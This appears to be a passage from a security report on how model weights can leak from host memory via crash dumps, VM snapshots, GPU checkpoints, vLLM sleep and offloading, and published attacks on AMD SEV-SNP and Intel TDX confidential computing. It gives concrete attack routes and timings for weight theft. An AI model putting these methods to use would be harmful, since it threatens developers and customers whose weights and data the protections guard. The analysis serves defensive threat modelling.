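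The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board found in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that Microsoft had no evidence or logs showing the key in a crash dump or leaving in one. Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses and still did not know how or when the group got the key. In November 2023, Microsoft told the Board that it had realised soon after publishing its September account that the account was inaccurate. It corrected the public account four months later, after repeated questions from the Board. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, judged that the dump theory had gone from "most probable" to "theoretically possible".

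The case is therefore not an example of theft through a crash dump, although people often cite the original version as one. It does show that Microsoft's engineers considered such a theft plausible, and that the company's rules at the time did not forbid staff to take dumps out of production. Microsoft has since banned this. The ban would protect weights better than scanning would, because scanners look for things that resemble passwords or keys, and weights resemble neither. Weights would be harder to overlook than a signing key, however, because they make a dump enormous, while a key takes up a few kilobytes at most.

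### Intruders who controlled VMware's management server

Companies with many ESXi hosts manage them from a server called vCenter. An attacker who takes over vCenter gains administrative control of every host and guest it manages, according to a Google security guide. In 2025, several security companies and government agencies reported such intrusions. Many involved BRICKSTORM, malware that gives attackers lasting, hidden access to the victim's systems.

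*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes cases that Google's security company Mandiant had investigated since March of that year. The victims included law firms, technology companies and providers of online software, and the intruders stayed undetected for an average of 393 days. In at least two cases, the intruders used vCenter to clone important Windows servers, such as password vaults and domain controllers (which hold an organisation's user accounts). They opened the clone's disk and copied out files, including the account database. Because they never switched the clone on, its security software never ran. One log shows that cloning a domain controller took about four and a half minutes and that the intruders deleted the clone 24 minutes later.

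In December 2025, *BRICKSTORM Backdoor*, by CISA, NSA and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were stealing cloned snapshots of virtual machines to extract credentials. At one organisation, the hackers had access from April 2024 until at least September 2025 and also exported cryptographic keys from a login server. CrowdStrike's *Unveiling WARP PANDA* says that a group using the same malware extracted data from snapshots of running virtual machines and prepared it for removal. It describes the snapshots as "thin-provisioned", a term for how disk space is allocated, so they were probably copies of disks.

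Opinions differ on how much VMware's software was to blame. Broadcom's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor to vSphere* says that the attackers relied on stolen credentials or similar means, not on a vulnerability in VMware's products. CrowdStrike found that the group it studied got into vCenter either with valid credentials or through flaws for which patches exist. Disk copying isn't specific to BRICKSTORM. In another intrusion, reported by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, the attackers shut down two domain controllers and opened their virtual disks.

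All these intruders copied disks, as far as the reports show. The clearest case of intruders reading memory is Fire Ant, a campaign that the security company Sygnia disclosed in July 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prolonged Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign Targets VMware Appliances*, the attackers took control of vCenter through a known flaw and extracted credentials from memory snapshots. The Hacker News (2025) adds that these included snapshots of domain controllers. Poston (2025), writing for the training company Hack The Box, says that the attackers searched the memory files of suspended or snapshotted machines with a disguised copy of Volatility. They also deleted snapshots to hide their activity.

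As of December 2026, there is no public report of anyone stealing a model's weights through a snapshot, a crash dump or introspection. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a live read may leave no trace. Logs may also be missing. Mandiant often could not work out how the BRICKSTORM intruders first got in, because the victims' logs did not go back far enough.

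The same access would have been dangerous to a company that kept a model on VMware. Cloning a guest that did not encrypt its own disk would have given the intruders the weight file. If the disk was encrypted, they would also have needed the key, which would have been harder to get from the GPU server because VMware does not support memory snapshots for passthrough guests. But the intruders chose password vaults and domain controllers, which seldom have GPUs and so are seldom subject to that restriction. With the credentials of an employee who is allowed to download the model, an intruder can fetch the weights from the developer's storage without touching the GPU server.

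## GPU checkpoints and other copies of weights in host memory

The host has no driver that can save the state of a passthrough GPU, but the guest's NVIDIA driver has a function that copies everything on the GPU into host memory. Serving and training programs also routinely put weights in host memory. An operator's memory dump leaves out GPU memory but includes all these copies.

### Saving a running GPU job

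CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs. The company's cuda-checkpoint tool suspends a CUDA program, and CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace), an open-source tool from outside NVIDIA, saves a Linux process to disk. CRIU can't save a GPU's state by itself because it handles only resources that Linux manages. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing CUDA Applications with CRIU* explains how the two tools work together:

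1. cuda-checkpoint locks the program's access to the GPU so that no new work can start there.
2. The GPU finishes the work it already has.
3. The driver copies the contents of GPU memory into the program's own host memory.
4. The program releases the GPU, and other programs can use it.
5. CRIU writes the program's memory, threads and open files to disk. The memory now includes everything that was on the GPU.

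To resume the job, CRIU recreates the process from disk. The driver then acquires a GPU, copies the data back to its original addresses and unlocks the program, which continues where it stopped.

The 2024 version could not move a job to a different GPU. According to NVIDIA's *CUDA Checkpointing*, the current driver can, if the new GPU has the same type of chip and enough memory. The driver can also bypass host memory by letting a second program access the job's GPU memory and copy its contents to other storage. CRIU's *GPU Checkpointing* describes a separate plugin for AMD GPUs.

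NVIDIA does not publish how cuda-checkpoint works. Finn found in *Reverse-engineering NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint for faster cold starts* that its copy of GPU memory is unencrypted data in the program's ordinary memory. Finn suspended a small program that kept a counter on the GPU, changed the number in the saved copy, and resumed the program, which continued counting from the new number. Someone with write access to that memory could therefore alter a model during a checkpoint as well as copy it.

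On Finn's consumer GPU, the driver copied data out at about 3 GiB per second and back at about 8 GiB per second (1 GiB is 1.07 GB). Most of the time copying out was spent preparing host memory to receive the data. After Finn removed that delay, data moved out at 15.5 GiB per second. Copying out the full memory of an 80 GB GPU would take about 25 seconds at the original rate and about 5 seconds at the faster one. *GPU Checkpoint/Restore Made Fast and Lightweight* presents a research system that takes checkpoints in 72% less time than NVIDIA's tool.

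cuda-checkpoint has to run in the same operating system as the job. In a passthrough guest, that is the guest's own system, so an administrator of the hypervisor would first have to get into the guest. However, many customers don't rent a whole virtual machine. They supply a container, which packages a program with the files it needs, and the provider runs it on an operating system that the provider controls. That provider can checkpoint the job without the customer's help.

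### Why cloud companies want GPU snapshots

"Serverless" providers start a copy of a customer's model when requests arrive and stop it when the requests stop, so that nobody pays for idle GPUs. This works only if new copies start quickly. Modal is a provider that runs customers' programs on GPUs from many cloud providers. *How we achieved truly serverless GPUs* (Frye, Belotti and Bubna, 2026) describes how Modal cut the time to start a model server from about 2,000 seconds to about 50. GPU snapshots made the last cut, from 300 seconds to 50. For a small language model on vLLM, the snapshots reduced the average start time from 96 seconds to 14.

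Between February and April 2026, Modal created about 700,000 snapshots that included GPU state and started about 15 million program copies from such snapshots. One model server may need several snapshots, because a snapshot made on one type of processor may not run on another. Each snapshot can cover only one GPU, because the software that passes data between GPUs often hangs when one pauses. Most of the models in these snapshots are therefore between a few gigabytes and a few tens of gigabytes, far smaller than the largest proprietary models.

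Operators can also use snapshots to move a job off a failing machine or make room for a more urgent one. Earlier tools recorded a program's calls to the GPU and replayed them on the new machine, which could be slow and give slightly different results. *CRIUgpu* (2025) instead uses the driver's checkpoint function to put CPU and GPU state into one snapshot, and tests this on jobs with one or several GPUs.

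NVIDIA introduced its own product, Dynamo Snapshot, in May 2026. It works with Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on many machines. An agent with administrator rights on each machine checkpoints the model server from outside its container and writes the result to shared storage, from which other machines can restore it. NVIDIA measured these sizes and CRIU restore times:

| Model | Checkpoint size | Standard CRIU | CRIU with NVIDIA's changes |
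|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6.2 GiB | 6.8 s | 2.4 s |
| Qwen3-8B | 26 GiB | 24 s | 4.7 s |
| gpt-oss-120b | 129 GiB | 119 s | 15 s |

The checkpoints are this small only because the server releases its KV cache first. Otherwise the smallest model's checkpoint would be about 190 GiB. In August 2026, NVIDIA's *Snapshotting GPU Workers* still described the product as a preview and its support for several GPUs as highly experimental. By default, the software deletes an automatic checkpoint along with its deployment, but the customer can keep it.

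Compute Engine never live-migrates GPU guests, but Google's Kubernetes service can also save a GPU job, including its weights, to Cloud Storage if the customer sets this up. Google Cloud's *About GKE Pod snapshots* lists support for jobs on a single A100 or H100, or on up to eight of the smaller L4 GPUs. The snapshot holds all of the program's memory, which may include passwords and keys as well as weights. Google tells customers to re-create encryption keys and certificates after a restore.

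As with other memory snapshots, anyone who can read the storage holding a GPU checkpoint can read the weights unless they are encrypted first. Restoring the checkpoint can create another copy in host memory, because Linux may keep the file in the page cache as it reads it. gVisor, the container software that Google and Modal use, avoids this by default for GPU jobs where the file system allows it, according to gVisor's *Checkpoint restore*.

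A snapshot can be useful without containing the weights. Frye and colleagues point out that reading weights from a snapshot is no faster than reading them from a normal file, because storage speed limits both. Snapshots save time by skipping slow preparation, such as compiling code for the GPU. NVIDIA has tested storing the weights separately from the rest of the snapshot. For gpt-oss-120b, this left 6.7 GiB in the checkpoint and put 74 GiB in a weight file. NVIDIA did this for speed, and its weight file is another copy to protect. But a customer could use the same split to keep weights out of snapshots and load them from the original encrypted file.

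### Copies made by serving and training software

Several common features put weights in host memory without any action by the operator. An ordinary host can read every copy listed in this table for as long as it remains in host memory.

| Feature | What it keeps in host memory | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM sleep, level 1 | All the weights | Until the model wakes |
| vLLM sleep, level 2 | Supporting data, and any weights the user selects | Until the model wakes |
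| Weight offloading | The weights that don't fit on the GPU | As long as the service runs |
| Optimizer offloading | A precise copy of the weights and the running averages | The whole training run |
| Staged checkpoint | The weights, usually with the rest of the training state | Until the software has written it to storage, or longer |

Sleep mode lets vLLM release most of its GPU memory without shutting down. vLLM (2025) presents it as a way for two models to share a GPU that has room for only one. Reloading a model at each switch can take 30 to 100 seconds or more, whereas a sleeping model can be restored quickly from host memory. A model that gets few requests might sleep for hours, with its weights in host memory the whole time.

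Another use is reinforcement learning, in which a model alternately generates answers and learns from them. The serving program sleeps while the training program uses the GPUs. vLLM's *Sleep Mode* recommends level 2, which discards the old weights, because training replaces them. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on four GPUs, level 2 frees 80 GiB per GPU and keeps only 2.35 GiB per GPU in host memory. If vLLM reloads the weights from a file when it wakes, they may pass through the page cache again.

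vLLM's remote commands for sleeping and waking exist only in its development mode, and its documentation says not to expose them to users. Someone who could send the sleep command could make vLLM move the weights into host memory at a time of their choosing.

Offloading lets people run a model that is too large for their GPUs. During inference, the serving program keeps part of the model in host memory and sends it to the GPUs when needed. The copy in host memory is incomplete, but the rest of the model is on the same server's GPUs.

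The optimizer is the part of the training software that updates the weights. In the earlier 70-billion-parameter example, its data makes up 840 of the 980 GB of training state, and offloading moves all 840 GB to host memory. This includes a 280 GB copy of the weights, stored at 4 bytes per parameter, which is a complete model and more precise than the one on the GPUs. If the host copied it while training continued, the result would again mix weights from several training steps.

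Staged checkpoints avoid that mixture. The software pauses training only while it copies the data to host memory, then writes that copy to storage in the background so that the GPUs don't have to wait. *CRUM* (2018) used an early form of this for scientific programs, and PyTorch, the most common software for training models, now offers it as asynchronous checkpointing.

Suppose eight GPUs hold the 980 GB of training state and each can send 25 GB per second to host memory. The pause lasts about 5 seconds. If the server writes to storage at 5 GB per second, the copy stays in host memory for more than three minutes. With a checkpoint every half hour, host memory holds a complete and consistent copy about 11% of the time. Some training systems keep the latest checkpoint in memory until the next one replaces it, to recover faster, so a copy is nearly always there. Encrypting the checkpoint file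 protects it in storage, but the host can still read the staged copy.

### Example: an eight-GPU server puts a model to sleep

The server from the previous section has eight H100s, 2 terabytes of main memory and a 500 GB model. Each GPU holds 62.5 GB of weights and uses most of its remaining 17.5 GB for the KV cache. If the customer bypassed the page cache during loading and set Linux to erase freed pages, a dump of main memory taken while the model answers requests contains none of the weights, apart from any that happen to be in a transfer buffer.

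The customer then puts the model to sleep at level 1. Each of the eight worker processes copies its 62.5 GB of weights to main memory, which takes 2.5 seconds at 25 GB per second, and discards its KV cache. The weights now take up 500 GB, a quarter of main memory. If the page cache still held the weight file, the two copies would take up half.

A KVM memory dump at this moment is a 2-terabyte file that contains the whole model. It probably contains little of what users recently wrote, because vLLM has discarded the KV cache. The weights are in eight sets of slices, one for each GPU. Anyone who wants to use them has to join the slices, but vLLM's public code shows how it divides the weights.

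Sleep also makes a dump harder to notice. The pause of almost 7 minutes for a dump of this size would be obvious if the model were answering requests. Because a sleeping model answers no requests, the customer may not notice the pause unless the guest is running another model.

At level 2, the dump would contain some supporting data but none of the weights, unless the page cache held them. Returning to service takes longer because vLLM has to load the weights again.

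The operator doesn't need cuda-checkpoint to copy the model. It would also save the remaining GPU state, which helps to resume the server. vLLM has an experimental feature that runs NVIDIA's checkpoint function after level-1 sleep, but its developers have tested it on four GPUs at most.

### No checkpoints in GPU confidential mode

cuda-checkpoint does not work in GPU confidential mode, which blocks the host from GPU memory. In *Inquiry on Checkpointing on Confidential Computing*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports getting the error "operation not supported" and asks whether this is deliberate. NVIDIA's reply confirms the limitation and treats the question as a request for the feature. It adds that live migration doesn't work either, because "a malicious infrastructure owner could live migrate your data to a machine THEY own". NVIDIA was investigating live migration but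 gave no date.

The limitation probably still applies in December 2026. The thread had no newer answer in September, and the November version of NVIDIA's checkpoint documentation doesn't mention confidential mode. The release notes (NVIDIA, 2025) and the later operations guide (NVIDIA, 2025) both list many other functions that confidential mode lacks, but neither covers checkpointing.

NVIDIA's reason applies more directly to live migration than to checkpoints. In a confidential VM, cuda-checkpoint would copy the GPU's contents into guest memory that the CPU encrypts, so the host still couldn't read them. The copy is at risk once it leaves the guest, so the guest would have to encrypt the checkpoint before writing it to disk, and the customer would have to withhold the key until the new machine had passed attestation. cuda-checkpoint only moves data between the GPU and memory, so other software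 would have to handle the encryption and the release of the key.

Live migration is possible for confidential guests that have no GPU. According to Google Cloud's *Release notes*, Google made it generally available in April 2026 for one machine type that uses SEV, an older form of AMD's memory encryption.

GPU checkpoints are not currently a way to get weights out of confidential mode, but only because that mode doesn't support them. This also means customers can't restore a model server from a GPU snapshot, so their servers start more slowly.

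Software can still copy weights to host memory in confidential mode. NVIDIA's operations guide lists ordinary copies between the GPU and host memory as supported, and sleep, offloading and staged checkpoints all rely on them. These copies may take longer in confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites a study in which swapping models was faster without it. Once the weights are in host memory, the GPU no longer protects them, and their security depends on the CPU's encryption of the guest.

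## AMD SEV-SNP: encrypted guests whose pages the host can still move

On AMD servers, SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) encrypts a guest's main memory. This protects every copy of the weights in the guest's private memory, including the page cache, the weights of a sleeping vLLM model and staged checkpoints. The hypervisor still decides where each page is stored and can have it moved. In 2025, two research groups showed that these moves can leak information.

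### Keys, page ownership and registers

The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the chip, creates a new key for each guest and loads it into the memory controller, which handles all traffic to and from DRAM. The controller encrypts data the guest writes and decrypts it when the guest reads it back, so programs in the guest need no changes. The cipher is AES-128 on Milan, AMD's third-generation EPYC server processors, and AES-256 on Genoa and later generations, according to the introduction *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026).

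With encryption alone, a hostile hypervisor could still change what a guest does by overwriting pages it cannot read, restoring old versions of them or swapping them. SEV-SNP prevents this with the reverse map table, which records the owner of every page of the server's physical memory and the guest address where the page belongs. The hardware blocks the hypervisor from writing to a guest's pages. No page can belong to two guests or appear at two addresses in the same guest, and a guest has to accept each new page before using it. AMD says the aim is to guarantee that a guest always reads the value it last wrote, or else gets an error.

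The processor's registers hold the values a program is currently working on, which may include part of a key. The processor also encrypts the register contents whenever control passes from the guest to the hypervisor.

A guest also has shared pages, which it leaves unencrypted to exchange data with the host and devices. An ordinary GPU cannot read the guest's private memory, so weights sent to the GPU pass through shared pages, where the host can copy them. NVIDIA's confidential mode is meant to prevent this by encrypting the traffic.

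### What the host's tools return

| Host function | Result for an SEV-SNP guest | What protects the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Memory dump | At most ciphertext from private pages; readable data from shared pages | Encryption |
| Introspection | Nothing usable from private memory | Encryption |
| Debug read | Readable pages, but only if the guest's policy allows debugging | A setting that the firmware enforces |
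| Moving memory to disk | Pages encrypted with a different key | Encryption |
| Live migration without a migration agent | Refused | The firmware does not export the guest |
| Moving pages within the server | Works, and the guest does not notice | Encryption, with the leaks described below |

On KVM, a dump may not contain even the ciphertext of a confidential guest's private pages. KVM can take these pages from guest_memfd, a separate pool that programs on the host cannot map, read or write (Dadhania and Roth, 2023, *Accounting and Page Migration Challenges in Secure Guests Using FD-based Private Memory*). But the operator controls the host's kernel and can remove this barrier. In *Relocate-Vote*, Yan, Huang and colleagues modified Linux to keep its access to a guest's private pages, which they could read only as ciphertext.

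Introspection fails at an early step because LibVMI needs the register that points to the guest's page tables, and the processor has encrypted that register. The page tables and the list of processes are also encrypted.

Each guest has a policy, a set of flags fixed at launch. If one of these flags allows debugging, the host can ask the Secure Processor to decrypt the guest's pages. The policy appears in the attestation report, so a customer can withhold the key to the weights from any guest that allows debugging.

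Before the host moves a page to disk, the Secure Processor encrypts it with a separate "offline" key and records a hash of it, so the host cannot later bring back an altered page. These protections don't cover data the guest itself sends out, such as a core dump written to an unencrypted disk.

### Why ciphertext is useless on another machine

The memory controller encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes. With each block, it mixes in a value called a tweak, which depends on the block's physical address. If P is the readable data, K the guest's key and T(a) the tweak for address a, the ciphertext is

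C = E_K(P ⊕ T(a)) ⊕ T(a)

where E_K stands for AES encryption and ⊕ combines two values bit by bit. If the hypervisor copies C to address b, the memory controller decrypts it with T(b) and produces nonsense. A copy is therefore useless even at another address on the same server.

A different server also lacks the key that encrypted the guest's memory. *Secure Live Migration of Encrypted VMs* (Feldman-Fitzthum and Murik) gives both reasons why the hypervisor cannot simply send the encrypted pages, as it would send an ordinary guest's memory. A component that can read the memory has to re-encrypt it for the transfer.

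### Two ways to migrate a guest

AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) provides for a migration agent, a separate SEV-SNP guest that the host binds to the customer's guest at launch. A migration without the guest's help works as follows:

1. The hypervisor has the Secure Processor encrypt all of the guest's pages with the offline key, in a form that does not depend on their old addresses.
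2. The Secure Processor sends the guest's context to the migration agent over an encrypted channel. The context includes the guest's policy, its launch measurement and the offline key. The guest can no longer run on the source host.
3. The agent sends the context to a trusted destination, typically another agent on the target host.
4. The target's Secure Processor installs the context. The hypervisor loads the pages, which the Secure Processor encrypts with a new memory key, and the guest resumes.

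The migration agent is part of the trusted computing base because the context contains the key to the exported pages. An agent that gave the context to the operator would expose everything in the guest's memory. AMD does not specify how agents transfer the context or decide where a guest may go. The guest's attestation report includes information about the agent, and AMD advises anyone checking it to check the agent's own report too. Customers can forbid migration agents in the guest's policy, but a guest without an agent has to shut down before it can move.

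This method is also very slow, because the Secure Processor has little computing power. Chen, Mi and colleagues (2024), in *CPC*, measured it extracting encrypted guest memory at 1.92 megabytes per second. Migrating a confidential guest with 2 GB of memory took 2,026 seconds, compared with 1.02 seconds for an ordinary guest. Both copies of the guest were on one server, so a single Secure Processor did the work of two. But even at the full 1.92 megabytes per second, exporting a guest with 160 GB of memory would take about 23 hours, while ordinary pre-copy could move it in 18 seconds over the fast network in the earlier example.

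AMD's faster method is guest-assisted migration. The guest contains a small program for receiving its memory, and the Secure Processor measures this program separately at launch. The target host starts only this program, and the Secure Processor there checks that it matches the original. Meanwhile, the guest keeps running on the source host and sends its own memory across, so the main CPU cores can handle most of the migration.

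Chen and colleagues also moved the migration work into the guest. In their prototype, the host lends the guest extra virtual processors, which run maintenance code that the customer trusts. Migration was 138 times faster than through the Secure Processor, which works out to about 15 seconds for the 2 GB guest. If the time grows in proportion to memory, a 160 GB guest would need about 20 minutes.

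Whichever method is used, the guest's memory must also arrive complete and up to date. Feldman-Fitzthum and Murik ask how the target can be sure that nobody has dropped a page or replaced it with an older version, since SEV-SNP is meant to protect the guest against both.

### Support in Linux, QEMU and Google Cloud

In 2024, live migration of SEV-SNP guests on KVM was still under development. Gupta's *SNP Live Migration with guest-memfd & mirror VM* presented two designs from AMD. In one, a temporary "mirror" virtual machine shares the guest's memory and prepares it for sending. This conflicted with guest_memfd, which tied each pool of private memory to a single virtual machine. The other design adds hidden virtual processors to the guest itself, but AMD had written only part of the code. No one appears to have publicly announced since then that either design is finished. The Linux code that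 Android published in May 2026 defines the policy flag for migration agents, but the flag alone does not make migration work. As of December 2026, operators who use standard Linux and QEMU probably cannot live-migrate these guests.

Google live-migrates some confidential VMs, but none that use SEV-SNP. Google Cloud limits live migration to N2D machines with Milan processors and plain SEV, created after January 15, 2024. In *Innovate with Confidential Computing* (July 2025), Kolga and Lo announced live migration for Google's Kubernetes machines of the same type, and said that the guest's memory pages stay encrypted throughout the transfer. All other confidential VMs have to stop for host maintenance, and those with SEV-SNP get one hour's notice.

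Plain SEV, the oldest version of AMD's technology, encrypts memory but leaves the registers readable to the hypervisor. SEV-ES also encrypts the registers, but neither version has the reverse map table, so a hypervisor can remap a guest's pages or restore old contents. In a bulletin about research on this weakness, AMD (2021) acknowledged that it could let an attacker run their own code inside the guest. Such code could read the weights without breaking the encryption. AMD has also stated that even SEV-ES was not designed to withstand a fully malicious hypervisor.

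Google customers must therefore choose between live migration and the stronger protection of SEV-SNP. Plain SEV still protects a guest from an administrator who only dumps its memory, but not from an intruder who controls the hypervisor and tampers with the guest. SEV-SNP guests, like guests with GPUs, stay on one host only because Google does not offer to migrate them.

### Heracles and Relocate-Vote

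The tweak in the formula above depends only on the address, so if a guest writes the same 16 bytes to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times. AMD has long warned that a hypervisor able to read ciphertext might use this to work out what a guest is doing. Changing the tweak with every write would prevent that, but the memory controller would have to store all the tweaks, which would slow memory considerably.

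For years, researchers could exploit the repetition only by waiting for a guest to write the same value to the same place again. Two attacks published in 2025 remove this limit by using the commands a hypervisor uses to rearrange memory. To move a page, the Secure Processor decrypts it and re-encrypts it for the new address, so the hypervisor can see how different pages look when encrypted at the same address.

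In *Heracles*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025) show how the host can test guesses about the guest's data. They sent network packets containing their guesses to the guest, which stored them in its encrypted memory. If a guess and the secret produce the same ciphertext at the same address, they are equal. Guessing 16 unknown bytes at once is infeasible because it would take 2^127 attempts on average. But much software handles data one byte at a time, and if the other 15 bytes of the block are known, finding the remaining byte takes at most 256 guesses.

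On a Milan server, the researchers recovered passwords as a user typed them, a cryptographic key, a web server's login cookie and data that the Linux kernel was copying. Recovering a random byte took 1.3 seconds on average and 2.5 seconds at worst. A 16-character password took 6.5 seconds, because they had to try fewer possible values than for random bytes.

Relocate-Vote works without guesses, by moving many of a guest's pages, one after another, to the same place in memory and counting which ciphertext appears most often in each block. The most common value in a computer's memory is usually zero, so the most common ciphertext almost always stands for zeros. After about 8 seconds of sampling, the host could tell which blocks of any page it moved there held only zeros. Testing a page took 2.02 milliseconds, including moving it back.

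The pattern of empty and filled blocks revealed a surprising amount in three tests:

- Linux hides where it loads program code by choosing among 8,388,608 possible addresses. For five widely used server programs, the attack reduced these to between 35 and 104 on average.
- From a program that was processing a CT scan of a head, the researchers recovered an approximate three-dimensional shape of the scanned object.
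- From a 13-billion-parameter language model, they could estimate the latitude and longitude of a place named in a user's question. They simulated what the host would see, so this was not a complete attack on a running guest.

The language model was unusual in that it sets many of its intermediate values to exactly zero. The attack requires these values to be in the guest's main memory, so a model that computes on a GPU would not expose them in this way. The test also concerned what a user had asked, not the weights.

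### AMD's response

Both groups informed AMD in January 2025. AMD confirmed their findings and covered Relocate-Vote and another group's report in one bulletin, *SEV Ciphertext Side Channel Attacks*. In May 2025, AMD published a new version of its firmware specification that restricts moving pages. According to Schlüter and colleagues, AMD called this a new feature rather than a response to Heracles. The restriction needs only a firmware update, so it can also protect older processors, but it makes memory harder to manage because operators move pages to combine scattered free space and to put idle memory on disk.

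Ciphertext hiding is the more thorough solution because it stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted contents of a guest's memory. This defeats all software-based attacks of this kind. It requires a fifth-generation EPYC processor (Turin, Zen 5) and, according to Yan and colleagues, an optional feature of the memory modules. The operator has to enable it, and the customer should require it in the guest's policy, because otherwise the guest will start even without it.

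Ciphertext hiding was difficult to obtain in 2025. Schlüter and colleagues could not turn it on with their own Zen 5 processors, although the processors reported supporting it. Yan and colleagues found that none of the three largest cloud companies offered it, mostly because their SEV-SNP machines used older processors. By August 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP* described it as a feature that guests can require on current processors. Customers still have to check that their provider's machines support it.

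AMD does not treat every such leak as a flaw. In its bulletin on *SNPeek*, another set of tools for observing guests, AMD said the techniques were known and outside what SEV-SNP is meant to prevent. It also pointed to ciphertext hiding on Zen 5.

### Could an operator get the whole model this way?

Heracles is far too slow to copy a model. At 1.3 seconds per byte, copying 140 gigabytes of weights would take almost 5,800 years. The researchers think better code could cut this to between 0.25 and 0.5 seconds per byte, but the copy would still take more than a thousand years. The attack also has to capture data as the guest writes it to memory whose previous contents are known, and a finished model's weights do not change after loading.

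A host could use Relocate-Vote to examine all 34 million pages of the same model in about 19 hours, but it would learn very little. For each 16-byte block, which holds eight 2-byte weights, the host would find out only whether all eight are zero, and in most models they almost never are.

HyperTheft, an earlier attack, was designed to steal a neural network's weights by watching ciphertext change. Yan and colleagues point out that it was incomplete because it assumed the host could already tell the model's memory writes from the guest's other writes.

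At Heracles' average speed, leaking a 32-byte key takes about 42 seconds. Schlüter and colleagues found that Linux copies the keys for dm-crypt, its standard disk encryption, into memory that it has just filled with zeros, as the attack requires. They did not report stealing such a key, but an operator who stole one and also held the guest's encrypted disk could decrypt the weight file and copy it at full speed. Customers can reduce this risk by releasing the key only to guests whose attestation report shows that ciphertext hiding is on.

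Flaws that disable the page protections altogether are even more dangerous. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) gained the ability to read and write a guest's memory at will, using only software. The Secure Processor did not check that the operator's start-up firmware had locked certain memory-routing settings, so a malicious operator could keep the reverse map table from being set up properly while the server reported that SEV-SNP was working. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the researchers could switch on debugging after the guest had passed attestation. If the Secure Processor takes about as long to decrypt a page as to move one, roughly a millisecond, decrypting 140 gigabytes would take less than 10 hours.

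AMD released firmware fixes for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors when the flaw became public in April 2026. In its bulletin, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, AMD rates the flaw as a threat only to the integrity of guests, which seems too mild given that the researchers could read the guests' memory. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes a related attack that makes the Secure Processor write values the attacker chooses.

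Firmware updates protect customers only if customers can verify that the operator has installed them. Normally the attestation report shows this, because the key that signs the report depends on the firmware version. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which a Milan processor derives these signing keys. An operator with that secret could run old, vulnerable firmware and sign reports that show it as up to date. The SEV-SNP machines that Yan and colleagues found in Amazon's cloud in 2025 all had Milan processors.

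## Intel TDX: live migration and the flaw found in it

Like AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) encrypts a guest's main memory and provides attestation. The main difference is that the hypervisor runs an SEV-SNP guest directly, within limits enforced by the hardware and the Secure Processor, but has to manage a TDX guest through the TDX module, a program that Intel writes and signs. The module can also live-migrate guests. In 2025, Google engineers found a flaw in this function that would have let a malicious operator read all of a guest's main memory.

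### The TDX module

The module runs on the server's main processor cores, in a mode that Intel reserves for it. It occupies memory that neither the hypervisor nor attached devices can access, and a loader checks the module's signature before starting it. The hypervisor has to call the module to create a guest, give it memory or let it run. When the guest stops running, control returns to the module, which saves the guest's registers before the hypervisor takes over.

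The module also sets up encryption by giving the memory hardware a separate key for each guest. The hypervisor has access only to the key's number. The module, rather than the hypervisor, writes the page tables for private pages, and the hypervisor can only request changes. A memory dump or introspection therefore gives the host nothing readable from private pages. As on AMD servers, the guest leaves some shared pages unencrypted to exchange data with devices.

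Each guest's attestation report lists its attributes, which include a debug flag and a migratable flag. The debug flag lets the host read the guest's memory and registers, and the migratable flag lets the module export the guest to another host. The module is supposed to reject any guest with both flags on, so the host should never be able to read a migratable guest.

*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint review by Google and Intel. According to the paper, TDX should protect a guest even if an attacker controls the hypervisor, the host's operating system and its start-up firmware. TDX does not guarantee that the guest keeps running, because the operator can always withhold memory or processor time.

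Because the module is software, Intel can add functions to it without designing a new processor. But the module can reach the private memory of the guests it manages, so a bug in it can expose the data that encryption protects.

### How a TDX guest moves to another host

The hypervisor cannot migrate a TDX guest by itself, because it can't read the guest's memory or judge whether the target host is safe. Intel assigns that safety check to a migration guest, a small confidential VM running on each of the two hosts. According to *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024), the hypervisor must link a migration guest to the customer's guest, or at least declare which one it will use, before the customer's guest starts. The customer's attestation report then includes a hash that identifies the migration guest.

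A live migration works as follows:

1. The target's hypervisor has its module create an empty guest, and links a migration guest to it.
2. The two migration guests attest to each other over a connection that the hypervisors provide. Each checks the other side against a migration policy, which covers permitted guest attributes, acceptable security versions of the firmware and the version of the migration protocol.
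3. If both checks succeed, the migration guests exchange session keys that the TDX modules have generated. Each gives the key it receives to its own module.
4. The source module encrypts the guest's fixed settings, including its attributes, and the target module imports them.
5. The guest keeps running while the source module exports its memory. If the guest changes a page that has already gone across, the module exports the page again. The target imports the versions in order, so an old one can't overwrite a newer one.
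6. The source module stops the guest and exports the state of its virtual processors, along with the pages that changed last.
7. The target module receives a token confirming that the guest can no longer run on the source. The guest can then start on the target even if some pages are still missing. These can arrive in any order, because the source no longer changes them. If the guest needs a missing page, the hypervisor can send that page next.

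Step 5 is a form of pre-copy, and transferring the late pages in step 7 is a form of post-copy. The token ensures that only one copy of the guest runs at a time. The customer's guest takes no part in the migration and gets no notice of it.

The hypervisors do all the carrying, but can read little of what they carry:

| What the hypervisor carries | Can it read the contents? |
|---|---|
| Private memory, including the page cache | No |
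| The guest's settings and processor state | No |
| The label on each encrypted bundle | Yes, but the module detects changes to it |
| Messages between the migration guests | No |
| Shared pages | Yes, it copies them as it would for an ordinary guest |

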